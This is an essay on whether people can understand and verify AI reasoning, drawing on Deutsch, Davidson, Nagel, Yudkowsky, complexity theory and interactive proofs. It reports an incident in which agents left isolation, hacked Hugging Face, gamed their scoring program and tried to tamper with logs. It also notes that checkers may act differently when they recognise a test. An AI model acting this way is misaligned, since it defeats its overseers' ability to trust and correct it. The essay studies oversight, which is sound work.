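1. To understand something is to have an explanation of it.
2. A mind can create explanations only by guessing and criticising its guesses.
3. So every mind that understands anything creates its understanding in fundamentally the same way.
4. So no mind can understand something that people could never understand.

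The last step doesn't follow, because two minds could both work by conjecture and criticism and still differ in which explanations they can find. Suppose a program looks for the formula behind some data by guessing polynomials, such as x² + 3x, and rejecting those that don't fit. If the data follow an endless sine wave, the program will reject every guess, because no polynomial is a sine wave. A program that works the same way but also guesses sines could find the formula quickly.

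Deutsch would presumably say that a program restricted to polynomials isn't an explainer, because it cannot change what sort of thing it guesses. He thinks the objectives of an inquiry are also ideas, which a thinking mind creates and improves during the inquiry. He says the whole space of ideas "must be open" to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for an artificial mind that can think as people do. But this only describes what a universal explainer would be. People have improved their ways of guessing, for instance by inventing calculus, but nobody knows whether they can go on doing so without limit.

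Deutsch also draws an analogy with systems for writing numbers. Tally marks become impractical for large numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number, so a small change to the system gave it unlimited reach. Deutsch thinks that human thought made a similar jump. However, the digits are universal only for whole numbers, since no finite string of them gives the square root of 2 exactly. A system is always universal for a particular domain, and proving that it is requires a precise description of both the system and the domain.

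Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had written out its rules. Nobody can write out the rules of a human mind, and Deutsch told Sana that we don't understand the program of a general intelligence "even in principle". His claim is therefore a conjecture, and he sometimes presents it as one. In the book, his "guess" is that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. The software half of the argument assumes that people already have the most general program there is, so it doesn't show that being able to run a program is enough to understand it.

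Deutsch also argues that the idea that some problems are beyond people is a bad explanation. He told Patel that anyone can say this of any problem, just as anyone could claim that Patel had turned into a robot with a prepared script a minute earlier. Someone who claims that something is impossible should explain why. Mathematicians can explain why no procedure can decide certain propositions, but Deutsch thinks that even these propositions would not put physics beyond us. If a law of nature contained a function *f* that nobody could evaluate, physicists could still write *f*(*x*) and study the function's properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the law.

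This is a good reason not to blame closure for any particular failure to understand, but it is not evidence that there are no limits to what people can understand. The accusation of supernaturalism is weaker, since in McGinn's example monkeys cannot understand electrons, and electrons are not supernatural.

Deutsch can reply that monkeys don't explain anything, so their limits aren't evidence about the limits of minds that do. This reply works only if the ability to explain is all or nothing. Patel challenges that with the example of a cat that tries to get through a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the door handle, though it has never seen anyone do this. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. If cats can have a limited form of creativity, perhaps human creativity is limited too.

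Deutsch answers that the cat's genes give it a very sophisticated program for things like jumping onto branches, and that this program also happens to work on handles. He says cats cannot tell a story, which he regards as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. In remarks that Nautilus published, he says that life without explanations can have knowledge only of things that affected whether some gene spread, so it cannot know about quasars. He may well be right about cats, but even a sharp difference between cats and people wouldn't rule out a further difference between people and some more capable mind.

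### Patel's objection from adults with very low literacy

Patel also asks whether all people can explain what the smartest people can. He cites the National Adult Literacy Survey, which put between 21% and 24% of American adults at its lowest level. He says these adults cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. If they could never understand quantum computing, some people are not universal explainers.

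The survey is a little less bleak than this. Its 1993 report noted that many adults at the lowest level could total a deposit slip, and that about a quarter of all adults at that level were immigrants who may still have been learning English.

Deutsch accepts that brain damage can prevent someone from learning to read a licence, but he says it can't be what prevents nearly a quarter of the population from doing so. He attributes the difference to software, which includes a person's culture and interests. The podcaster Brett Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to learn it. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would have to learn much more than a language before they could understand quantum computing.

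Patel replies with studies of identical twins who grew up in different families. He says that their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days, and that culture can't easily explain this. Deutsch suggests that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half. Patel finds it odd that parents would respond so reliably to a trait that researchers have failed to identify.

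Patel seems to have the stronger argument here. Deutsch's alternative is a bare possibility, much like the ones he dismisses elsewhere as bad explanations. Still, the twin studies suggest only that genes affect how well people do on tests. They don't measure what anyone could learn in unlimited time, so they don't refute universality. But if someone studied quantum computing for forty years and got nowhere, Deutsch could always say that they needed longer or didn't want it enough. He describes his view that all interesting problems are soluble as a philosophical theory, and accepts that experiments could not disprove it.

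For an overseer, it may not matter much who is right. If the culture they grew up in keeps them from understanding an AI's argument, they may need years of education to follow it.

### Davidson and Nagel on alien concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea of thoughts we could never understand, without relying on any theory of brains or computers. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asks whether a way of thinking could be so foreign that none of it could be translated into our language.

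People who believe in such schemes often say that each one fits the facts in its own way. Davidson replies that fitting the facts just means being true. An alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences were mostly true but impossible to translate. He thinks we can make no sense of this, because our best account of truth, the logician Alfred Tarski's, depends on translation. On this account, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German. Without a translation, we would have no grounds for calling an alien's noises true, or even for calling them a language.

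Davidson considers a possible way around this, in which we can translate Saturnian and a Saturnian tells us that they are translating Plutonian, which no human can understand. He answers that we would then have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. An overseer could face the same doubt if one AI reported on another's reasoning. But the doubt is about our translation, and the Plutonians could have thoughts whether or not anyone on Earth could confirm it.

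Thomas Nagel makes a related objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the level of a nine-year-old's. They have a language, which we could translate into part of our own, but they can never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. He then supposes that they are the only people who exist. Gödel's theorem would still be true, and they still couldn't understand it. If one of their philosophers suspected that some truths were beyond them, another could use Davidson's arguments to reply that the suspicion made no sense. The second philosopher would be wrong. Nagel thinks we are probably in a similar position, whether or not higher beings exist who could tell us so.

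This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that we must be able to conceive of whatever is real. It doesn't affect Davidson's claim about total failure of translation, because Nagel's people share many of our concepts. Partial failure is also more likely with AI. Language models learn from human writing, so it would be surprising if none of their reasoning could be translated, but a model might share nearly all our concepts and have a few that we could never acquire. Davidson also doubted that we could clearly identify partial differences between conceptual schemes, since an interpreter can often treat a difference in concepts as a difference in beliefs. But the interpreter's difficulty in telling these apart doesn't show that people could acquire every concept.

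Deutsch could ask what keeps Nagel's people at the level of nine-year-olds. Real children grow up, and if these people lacked only memory or speed, tools could help them. Nagel stipulates that they never improve. Patel was trying to find a real example of a limited explainer, but Nagel's example shows only that one is conceivable.

### What universality would mean for an overseer

If Deutsch is right, no AI's reasoning is permanently beyond human understanding. An overseer who didn't understand an AI's reasoning would know that more time, better tools or a better explanation could help. But they might have to make a decision long before they understood it.

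Deutsch thinks that early humans could already create explanations, but that hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis followed because their cultures suppressed new ideas. So minds with no limit on what they can understand might still understand very little for an extremely long time. People who have to approve or reject an AI's plan by a deadline may therefore not understand it in time, even if they could eventually.

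If Popper is right, an AI can't transfer its understanding directly to an overseer, who has to guess what the AI means and may guess wrong. Deutsch told Sana that because people are general-purpose explainers, "there is no upper limit to the size of error we can make". An overseer could believe they had followed an AI's argument and approve something quite different from what it proposed.

Universality also wouldn't help an overseer predict what an AI will think of next. Deutsch argues that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, what it will never think. He wants AGIs to have the same rights as humans rather than be controlled more tightly, and he thinks that using rewards and punishments to dominate their decisions would damage their creativity.

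All of this is about AGIs, and Deutsch doesn't think today's systems are AGIs. He told Sana that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, but that they are moving in almost the opposite direction from AGI. In *David Deutsch*, a December 2025 interview in The Spectator, he says that AI researchers are nowhere near achieving AGI and that existing language models are not the way to get there. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with him on July 30, 2026, about the limitations of language models.

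SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reported that David Deutsch spoke with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in September 2025. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and explained why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the solution. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would convince him that the model had general intelligence.

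If Deutsch is right about current systems, his argument that all explainers think alike doesn't apply to them. A chess engine may choose a move because it did best in a search of millions of positions, and there may be no explanation in the machine for anyone to learn. Deutsch could still say that people can work out why the move is good, but they would have to create that explanation from scratch. The mathematicians who simplified OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture were in a better position, because the model had produced an argument they could start from. That argument seems almost certain to have contained some explanation, whatever kind of program wrote it.

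## Limits of time, memory and background knowledge

Even if Deutsch is right that people can come to understand anything that can be explained, an overseer has limited time, memory and background knowledge. An AI's work could therefore be too much for them to follow without containing any idea that humans can't understand.

Reading is the simplest case, and some invented figures illustrate it. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 250 × 60 × 2,000 = 30 million words. If a thousand copies of an AI each write 50 words a second, day and night, their daily output is:

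1,000 × 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 billion words

That is 144 years of work for one reader. Keeping up would take 52,560 full-time readers (144 × 365), and each would read about one fifty-thousandth of the whole.

They could instead read a random sample of 1%, which would need only about 526 readers and would give a good estimate of how often a common fault occurs. But if the result depends on one false step, there is only a 1% chance that the sample includes it.

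Investigators faced a smaller version of this problem in 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to stay isolated had used an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days the three investigators spent at OpenAI trying to understand what had happened. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. To read them all in six eight-hour days, each investigator would have had to read about eight a minute. They used AIs to help, and had no strong reason to think those AIs would sabotage the investigation.

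### Enlarging a mind and handing over the work

Deutsch calls it a fallacy to worry that artificial minds will run on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use "that very computer or that very technology" to think just as fast. The technology could enlarge the overseer's own mind, perhaps through an implant, but an overseer who uses the computer normally gives it the work and reads its conclusions.

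Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that the important things Einstein wrote down ended up back in his head, where he could reason further with them. The commenter accepts that if better hardware slowly became part of their brain, they might come to understand anything. But this future self might be unable to explain what it understood to the present one, just as the commenter could not have explained to their kindergarten self what group theory implies for semiconductors.

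Enlarging the overseer's mind would be a much better remedy, because the overseer could then follow the AI's argument directly, but nobody knows how to do it. Brain implants have helped paralysed people to move cursors and produce speech, but they don't make anyone think a thousand times faster. Patel doubted that the speed and memory of brains could be expanded easily. Even if they can be, Deutsch's argument gives no reason to expect this to happen before the AI that makes it necessary is built. An AI can move to faster chips as soon as they are available, whereas speeding up a brain would probably take decades of medical research. If AIs did that research, people would have to trust the AIs' work on their brains before they could check it properly.

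Memory raises a similar difficulty. An overseer can store as much as they like on paper and disks, but can't think about it all at once. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the overseer wants to know whether any two of them conflict. There are about 50 million pairs to compare, which at ten seconds a pair would take roughly 69 years of full-time work. A mind that could hold the whole argument in view might notice a conflict without checking each pair.

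An overseer can already hand the work to another machine, but they would then be relying on a checker instead of following the argument. If a second AI reads the 4.3 billion words and reports no problems, the overseer needs reason to think that it can spot mistakes and will report them. The overseer can plant errors and count how many the checker catches. This test is useful, but it covers only errors that somebody knew how to plant, and the checker might behave differently if it recognised the test.

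### Feasible and infeasible computation

Deutsch distinguishes limits that come from lack of time and memory from limits on what a machine can compute at all. He told Patel that people understand universality only once they make this distinction. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to limits of time and memory. He points out that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the question is which of them anyone can feasibly compute. He also argues that some differences in quantity are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, or between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

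Computer scientists make this precise by asking how the number of steps grows with the size *n* of a problem. If it grows like *n*², a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the same problem takes about 10³⁰. They generally call polynomial growth, such as *n*², efficient and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, inefficient. Aaronson admits that this distinction is rough. An exponential method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one that took *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But methods like these seldom come up.

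One of his arguments concerns the claim that no computer could ever hold a conversation as a person does. Suppose people never need more than 10²⁰ bits of conversation to decide whether they are talking to a person. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply beside each one. A computer that only looked up replies would pass for a person, so the task is computable, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. Anyone who argues about what computers can do therefore has to consider resources.

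The claim that a person could carry out any computation an AI can, given enough time, leaves out how much time that would take. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. A person doing one a second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. Deutsch can fairly reply that this gap is a fixed ratio, which the person could close by using another chip. But that chip would then be doing the calculating, and the overseer would have to trust it.

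Aaronson also suggests that knowing something often means having a method for answering questions about it in a reasonable time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that resembles Pomerance's contest problem. Most people could confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers contain the same information. It seems reasonable to apply this standard to claims about understanding too, so a deadline can matter as much to an overseer as closure does.

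### What extra speed can buy

These limits apply to AIs as well. Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to try all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* yes-or-no choices. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) calculates that a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time, because ten more choices multiply the number of combinations by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With sixty choices, a machine that tries a million combinations a second needs about 36,600 years. The faster machine needs about 37 years, but with seventy choices it takes about as long as the slower machine does with sixty.

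Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, and accepts that many instances would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Princeton University's *Intractability* calculates that 10⁷⁹ supercomputers, one for each electron in the universe, would execute 10¹⁰⁸ instructions if they all ran for 10¹⁷ seconds at 10¹² instructions a second. But a list of 1,000 cities has far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. Programs have still found the shortest route for some lists of tens of thousands of cities, because they can rule out enormous numbers of routes without trying them.

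A thousandfold advantage in speed is decisive for reading but almost worthless for exhaustive search. Garey and Johnson note that most exponential methods are variations on exhaustive search, while efficient methods usually come from a deeper insight into the problem's structure. If an AI solves a search problem that no one else could solve, it has therefore probably found some structure that people missed. This is fairly encouraging for an overseer, because the AI might be able to explain its insight.

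An AI could, however, have a method that exploits real structure in a problem without being able to explain that structure. People were in a similar position with the simplex method, a standard procedure for allocating limited resources as well as possible. It can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems, but it is usually fast in practice. When Garey and Johnson wrote, people had used it for about thirty years and could say very little about why it worked so well.

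### Facts the overseer doesn't have

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, defines what he calls strong cognitive uncontainability using the example of a 10th-century householder who is shown a plan of an air conditioner. More speed and memory would not by themselves help the householder, since the plan is short and the householder's brain is presumably as good as a modern engineer's.

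An AI is cognitively uncontainable in some domain if people cannot imagine or search through all its options there. Chess programs are uncontainable in this sense. According to Arbital, if you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well as it does. But people know the rules of chess and can recognise checkmate when they see it. Uncontainability is strong when the AI uses facts that people don't know, so that they might not recognise its solution as good even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky adds in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* that people may then be unable to put a low upper limit on how well the AI could do.

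Strong uncontainability is quite different from cognitive closure, because the missing facts may be easy to explain. An air conditioner squeezes a fluid, which makes it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The fluid then expands, turns cold and soaks up heat from the room. A householder who heard this explanation would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a swindler could give an equally clear explanation of a machine that did nothing. To tell the true explanation from the false one, the householder needs evidence for the facts themselves, such as feeling air warm up when it is squeezed in a cylinder.

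Checking a plan could be a lot of work if the plan depends on many unfamiliar facts. An overseer who is 95% sure of each of ten independent facts should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). With fifty such facts, the figure falls to about 8%.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and ways of influencing people have often come as a surprise. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the technology of the 20th, even though its inventors were human too. He asks why our generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

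Deutsch gives a more recent example in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast episode with the psychologist Steven Pinker. If people in 1900 had been asked what knowledge would be needed to generate plenty of electricity in 2000, he says, none would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. He argues that a machine unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. An overseer in 1900 who approved only plans based on familiar physics would also have rejected nuclear power.

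But Yudkowsky observes that people know some domains very well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so we can be confident that no AI will turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents. He also draws weak evidence from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. Faster-than-light travel would make their absence even harder to explain, so it is probably impossible even for the most capable minds. And no AI is strongly uncontainable in every domain, since anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly.

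The historical argument seems convincing for biology, psychology and politics, where people still make surprising discoveries under everyday conditions. It is weaker for physics and chemistry, where new theories have to agree with an enormous number of existing measurements. This is why engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges. An overseer could therefore worry much less about unknown facts when reviewing a bridge than when reviewing a drug or a public information campaign.

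Yudkowsky leaves open whether some useful domains are entirely beyond human concepts. If so, an AI's methods might be impossible to explain to us even after we had seen them work, just as no one could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. He excludes the trivial case in which people simulate another mind's understanding by following rules and storing the results on paper. The question therefore remains open even if Deutsch is right about hardware, and neither history nor the mathematics of computation settles it.

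### When a trial run can replace understanding

The householder could also have the machine built and switched on without studying the physics. That trial takes only minutes, and even someone who thinks a spirit does the cooling has good reason to believe the result.

The trial is poor evidence that the machine does nothing else. Around 1930, manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons in cooling equipment, largely because they were much less poisonous than earlier refrigerants. The equipment worked in every trial. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from the chemistry of these gases that they would damage the ozone layer, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Nobody could have noticed the damage by checking that a room was cool, and scientists had to understand the mechanism to know where to look.

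Rare harms are also hard to find because a trial may be too small to include any. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no such injury (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Researchers would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Trials can also be too slow. Pinker told Walker that knowledge will limit how fast AI can advance, because somebody has to run the randomised trials that show whether a treatment works. Deutsch agreed that experiments take time however fast an AI thinks. This gives overseers some time to keep up in medicine, where the AI has to wait for the same results. They have much less time in mathematics or software, where an AI may finish a thousand projects before anyone has read the first. An AI might offer a simulation in place of a slow experiment, but the overseer would have to judge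 whether the simulation was accurate.

A capable AI may interfere with the trial itself. In a blog post on the Hugging Face incident, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. A good score from such a trial is worth very little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly analyses the logs of what agents did as well as counting their successes, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the reading that a trial was supposed to avoid.

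Some trials are too dangerous to run. Pinker thinks many of the harms of AI systems, like those of other technologies, will become apparent only after people have built the systems, and Deutsch agrees about today's AI. Deutsch recalls that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day of its public demonstration. Railways later became safer, but people can learn from an accident only if enough of them survive it.

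Patel asked Deutsch about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch was reluctant to stop any research, but he thought it might be reasonable to find out how to make laboratories more secure first. He regards this as a scheduling problem, which is also a good way to approach an AI's plan. An overseer can start with the tests that do the least damage if they go wrong, and move on to riskier ones only after those succeed. But to order the tests this way, the overseer needs to know which parts of the plan are dangerous, and that may depend on information that only the AI has.

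## What mathematics proves about a weak checker and a strong prover

An overseer who can't follow an AI's reasoning or safely try out its plan can still question the AI. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much a weak checker can learn by questioning a far more powerful prover that may be lying. Their theorems are probably the best reason to think that people could verify reasoning they could never have produced. But the theorems cover only claims stated with complete precision, and few of the claims that worry overseers have been stated that way.

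### Short answers that are quick to check

Suppose a map shows 100 towns and the roads between them, and someone wants to colour each town red, green or blue so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. There are 3¹⁰⁰ ways to colour the towns, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so nobody could try them all. But if an AI produces a colouring, anyone can check it by going through the roads one at a time. If no colouring works, nothing the AI produces will pass this check.

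Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can test in a polynomial number of steps, and no certificate passes when the answer is "no". For instance, 83 is a certificate that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90. "Does this theorem have a formal proof of at most a million symbols?" is also in NP, because a program such as Lean can check a formal proof line by line.

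Problems in NP have short, easily checked proofs when the answer is yes, but may not when the answer is no. One such problem is whether towns can be coloured with three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. A valid colouring proves that they can, but proving that they can't is much harder. Sometimes there is a quick reason, such as four towns that all have roads to one another, but nobody knows of a type of short proof that works in every case. This matters because overseers often want assurance that something can't happen, for example that no input will make a program reveal its passwords.

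### Questions the prover can't predict

A checker can verify much more by asking the prover randomly chosen questions. Aaronson illustrates this with Merlin, an all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard who wants to convince King Arthur that two networks of about 10,000 points are different. Two networks count as the same if one can be turned into the other by moving its points around without breaking any links.

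Arthur secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its points and asks Merlin which one he started with. If the networks are different, Merlin can always tell, because he has unlimited computing power. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no clue, so Merlin can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

In an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim with high probability, but no prover, however clever, is likely to convince the checker of a false one. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) sets the probability of acceptance at 2/3 or more for a true claim with an honest prover, and at 1/3 or less for a false claim with any prover. The checker can repeat the conversation to make the chance of error as small as needed.

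Aaronson points out that Arthur also relies on the physical assumption that Merlin can't see into his study. If Merlin could, he would answer every question correctly even when the networks were the same. Overseers can't take this assumption for granted with AI, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the logs of their own evaluation.

### The sum-check protocol

The most important interactive proof lets a checker confirm the total of an enormous sum without adding it up. A tiny example shows how it works. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so 124 is the same as 23. The prover and the checker both know the formula

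g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y

and the prover claims that its values add up to 10 when x and y each range over 0 and 1. Here the checker could simply add 0 + 3 + 1 + 6, but the same steps work for sums with trillions of terms.

1. The prover sends the formula 4x + 3 and claims that it equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say x = 5, and calculates 4 × 5 + 3 = 23. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
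3. The prover sends 13y + 5 and claims that it equals g(5, y). The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 5 and 18, and confirms that they add up to 23.
4. The checker picks another random number, say y = 7, and calculates 13 × 7 + 5 = 96. The original formula gives g(5, 7) = 70 + 5 + 21 = 96 too, so the checker accepts.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 12. Sending the true formula, 4x + 3, would reveal the lie, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 6x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. Two different straight lines meet at most once, even modulo 101, and these two meet at x = 0. If the checker picks any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim. At x = 5, for example, 6x + 3 gives 33, but the correct value is 23. The prover can send 23y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 33, but this agrees with the true formula, 13y + 5, only at y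 = 0. If the checker picks y = 7, the false formula gives 166, which is 65 modulo 101. The checker calculates g(5, 7) = 96 and rejects the claim.

The prover gets two chances to be lucky, each with probability at most 1/101, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound, which is the highest power of each variable, added up and divided by the prime. With 40 variables, none raised above the first power, the sum being checked has more than a trillion terms, but the checker needs only 40 short rounds and one calculation with the original formula. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 101, a false claim has less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of surviving.

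All this depends on the prover answering before it learns the next random number. A prover that knew the checker would pick x = 5 could send 15x + 49. The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 113, which is 12 modulo 101, so it would pass the first test. At x = 5 it gives 124, which is 23 modulo 101, the correct value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the conversation, and the checker would accept the false claim.

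### What a weak checker can learn

Sums are useful because they can express logical claims. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The rules for colouring the towns can then be written as a formula that equals 1 for every colouring that works and 0 for every other. The sum of this formula over all colourings counts the ones that work, so "no colouring works" becomes "the sum is 0". The prime must be larger than the number of colourings, or a large count could look like 0. The checker can now confirm, without searching, that none of the 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings works.

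Lund and colleagues used a related method to verify the permanent, a number that counts, for instance, the ways to pair off *N* boys and *N* girls so that everyone knows their partner. The prover breaks its claim about a large table of acquaintances into claims about smaller tables. The checker merges these claims two at a time by asking the prover for a formula that covers both and testing it at a random point. If either claim was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too. The process ends with one claim about a single number, which the checker can test alone.

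This result surprised theorists, who had generally believed that interactive proofs could do little more than NP. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, the result dates from December 13, 1989, and Adi Shamir extended it 13 days later. In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that a weak checker can verify the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. PSPACE is the class of such problems, and IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. The theorem also implies that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover.

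Games illustrate how much this helps the checker. Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win within a certain number of moves. A written proof would need a reply to every possible defence, which could make it exponentially long. Someone who played against the AI and lost would show only that it could beat them, since testing the claim by playing would require a perfect defence. *Lecture 14* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) compares interactive proofs with games of this kind and notes that a checker who asks random questions can achieve as much as a clever opponent. So a weak player could verify the claim by asking the AI random questions.

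Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, but a real AI has limits. An honest AI may be unable to compute the answers to the checker's questions, in which case the checker learns nothing. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces the development of more efficient methods, including some in which the prover sends one short message and the checker asks no questions. Those methods rely on cryptography, so they protect the checker only from provers that can't break it. Shamir's theorem doesn't need that assumption, which is an uncomfortable one to make about a superhuman AI.

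*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, adapts the protocol to the rounded arithmetic that computers normally use for decimals and that neural networks also use. Methods like this might one day let a company prove that it had run a particular model on a particular question. The answer could still be wrong, because the proof would show only that it came from that model.

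### Conviction without insight

Aaronson distinguishes three notions of proof. A proof can be an explanation that makes a mathematician certain of a claim and, ideally, helps them understand it. It can also be a list of symbols that follows the rules of a formal system. Computer scientists also count as a proof any process that can end with a particular result only if the claim is true. Arthur's conversation with Merlin is a proof of this third kind, if one accepts a tiny chance of error.

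Arthur gains no understanding of why the claim is true from the proof. Merlin only tells him which network Arthur started with, which Arthur already knew. Arthur can't use the conversation to convince anyone else, since he could have written Merlin's answers himself. Computer scientists call this kind of proof zero-knowledge, because the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true.

The map of towns has a zero-knowledge proof too. The prover takes a colouring that works, swaps the three colours around at random and hides each town's colour under a cup. The checker picks one road, and the prover lifts the cups at its two ends. If the colours match, the prover has cheated. If they differ, the checker has only seen two different colours, as they would for any road. The prover swaps the colours again before each new round, so the checker can't piece the colouring together.

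If the map has 200 roads and no colouring works, each round has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the prover. After 2,000 rounds, a dishonest prover has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of escaping detection. On a computer, encryption replaces the cups. Lund and colleagues point out that if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as cryptographers assume, then everything in PSPACE has a zero-knowledge proof. An AI could therefore convince mathematicians that it had a formal proof of a famous conjecture without showing them any of it.

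Probabilistically checkable proofs achieve something similar in writing. A small sample of an ordinary proof will probably miss a single false step, but these proofs spread every error across the whole document. Suppose a proof contains the numbers 3 and 7. The prover could instead write out all 101 values of 4x + 3 modulo 101, which is 3 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1. Changing the 7 to an 8 would turn the formula into 5x + 3, which differs from 4x + 3 at 100 of the 101 places. A checker who looked at one place at random would almost certainly notice the change.

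Computer scientists proved in the early 1990s that every claim in NP has a proof in which errors spread like this. The checker reads only a fixed number of symbols, however long the proof is, and has at least an even chance of rejecting any supposed proof of a false claim. Each repetition of the test reduces the chance of error, as Goldreich points out in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*. The prover must not be able to alter the text after learning where the checker will look. The checker may not know how an accepted argument goes or which step of a rejected one was wrong.

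These methods would work even if the AI's proof used ideas to which people are cognitively closed. The checker needs to understand only the claim and why the method of questioning works. The method is the same for every claim, so people can study it long before they need to use it. Overseers who can't follow the mathematics behind it can rely on the many people who can.

### What no general test can do

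Other theorems seem to count against oversight. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose somebody had a perfect test for whether a program ever sends the message "launch". For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P with its messages blocked and sends "launch" if P finishes. Testing the new program would reveal whether P ever finishes. But Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that used the method on itself and then did the opposite of what the method predicted.

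Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) apply Rice's theorem to safety in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems about what AI or its overseers cannot do. They write that nobody can contain a superintelligence by recognising its harmful intent in advance, because no test can identify every harmful program. They also conclude that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. This goes too far, because Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on every program, but an overseer usually has one program to judge. For example, anyone can prove that a program which prints "hello" and stops will never send "launch".

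Researchers can also prove properties of particular useful programs. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) mentions a team coordinated by Microsoft Research whose software finds proofs that certain operating-system programs will finish. An overseer could refuse to run any program that didn't come with a proof of the property they cared about. They would reject some harmless programs but would never need the universal test that Rice's theorem rules out. For a large neural network, the more serious difficulties are its size and the lack of a precise property to prove.

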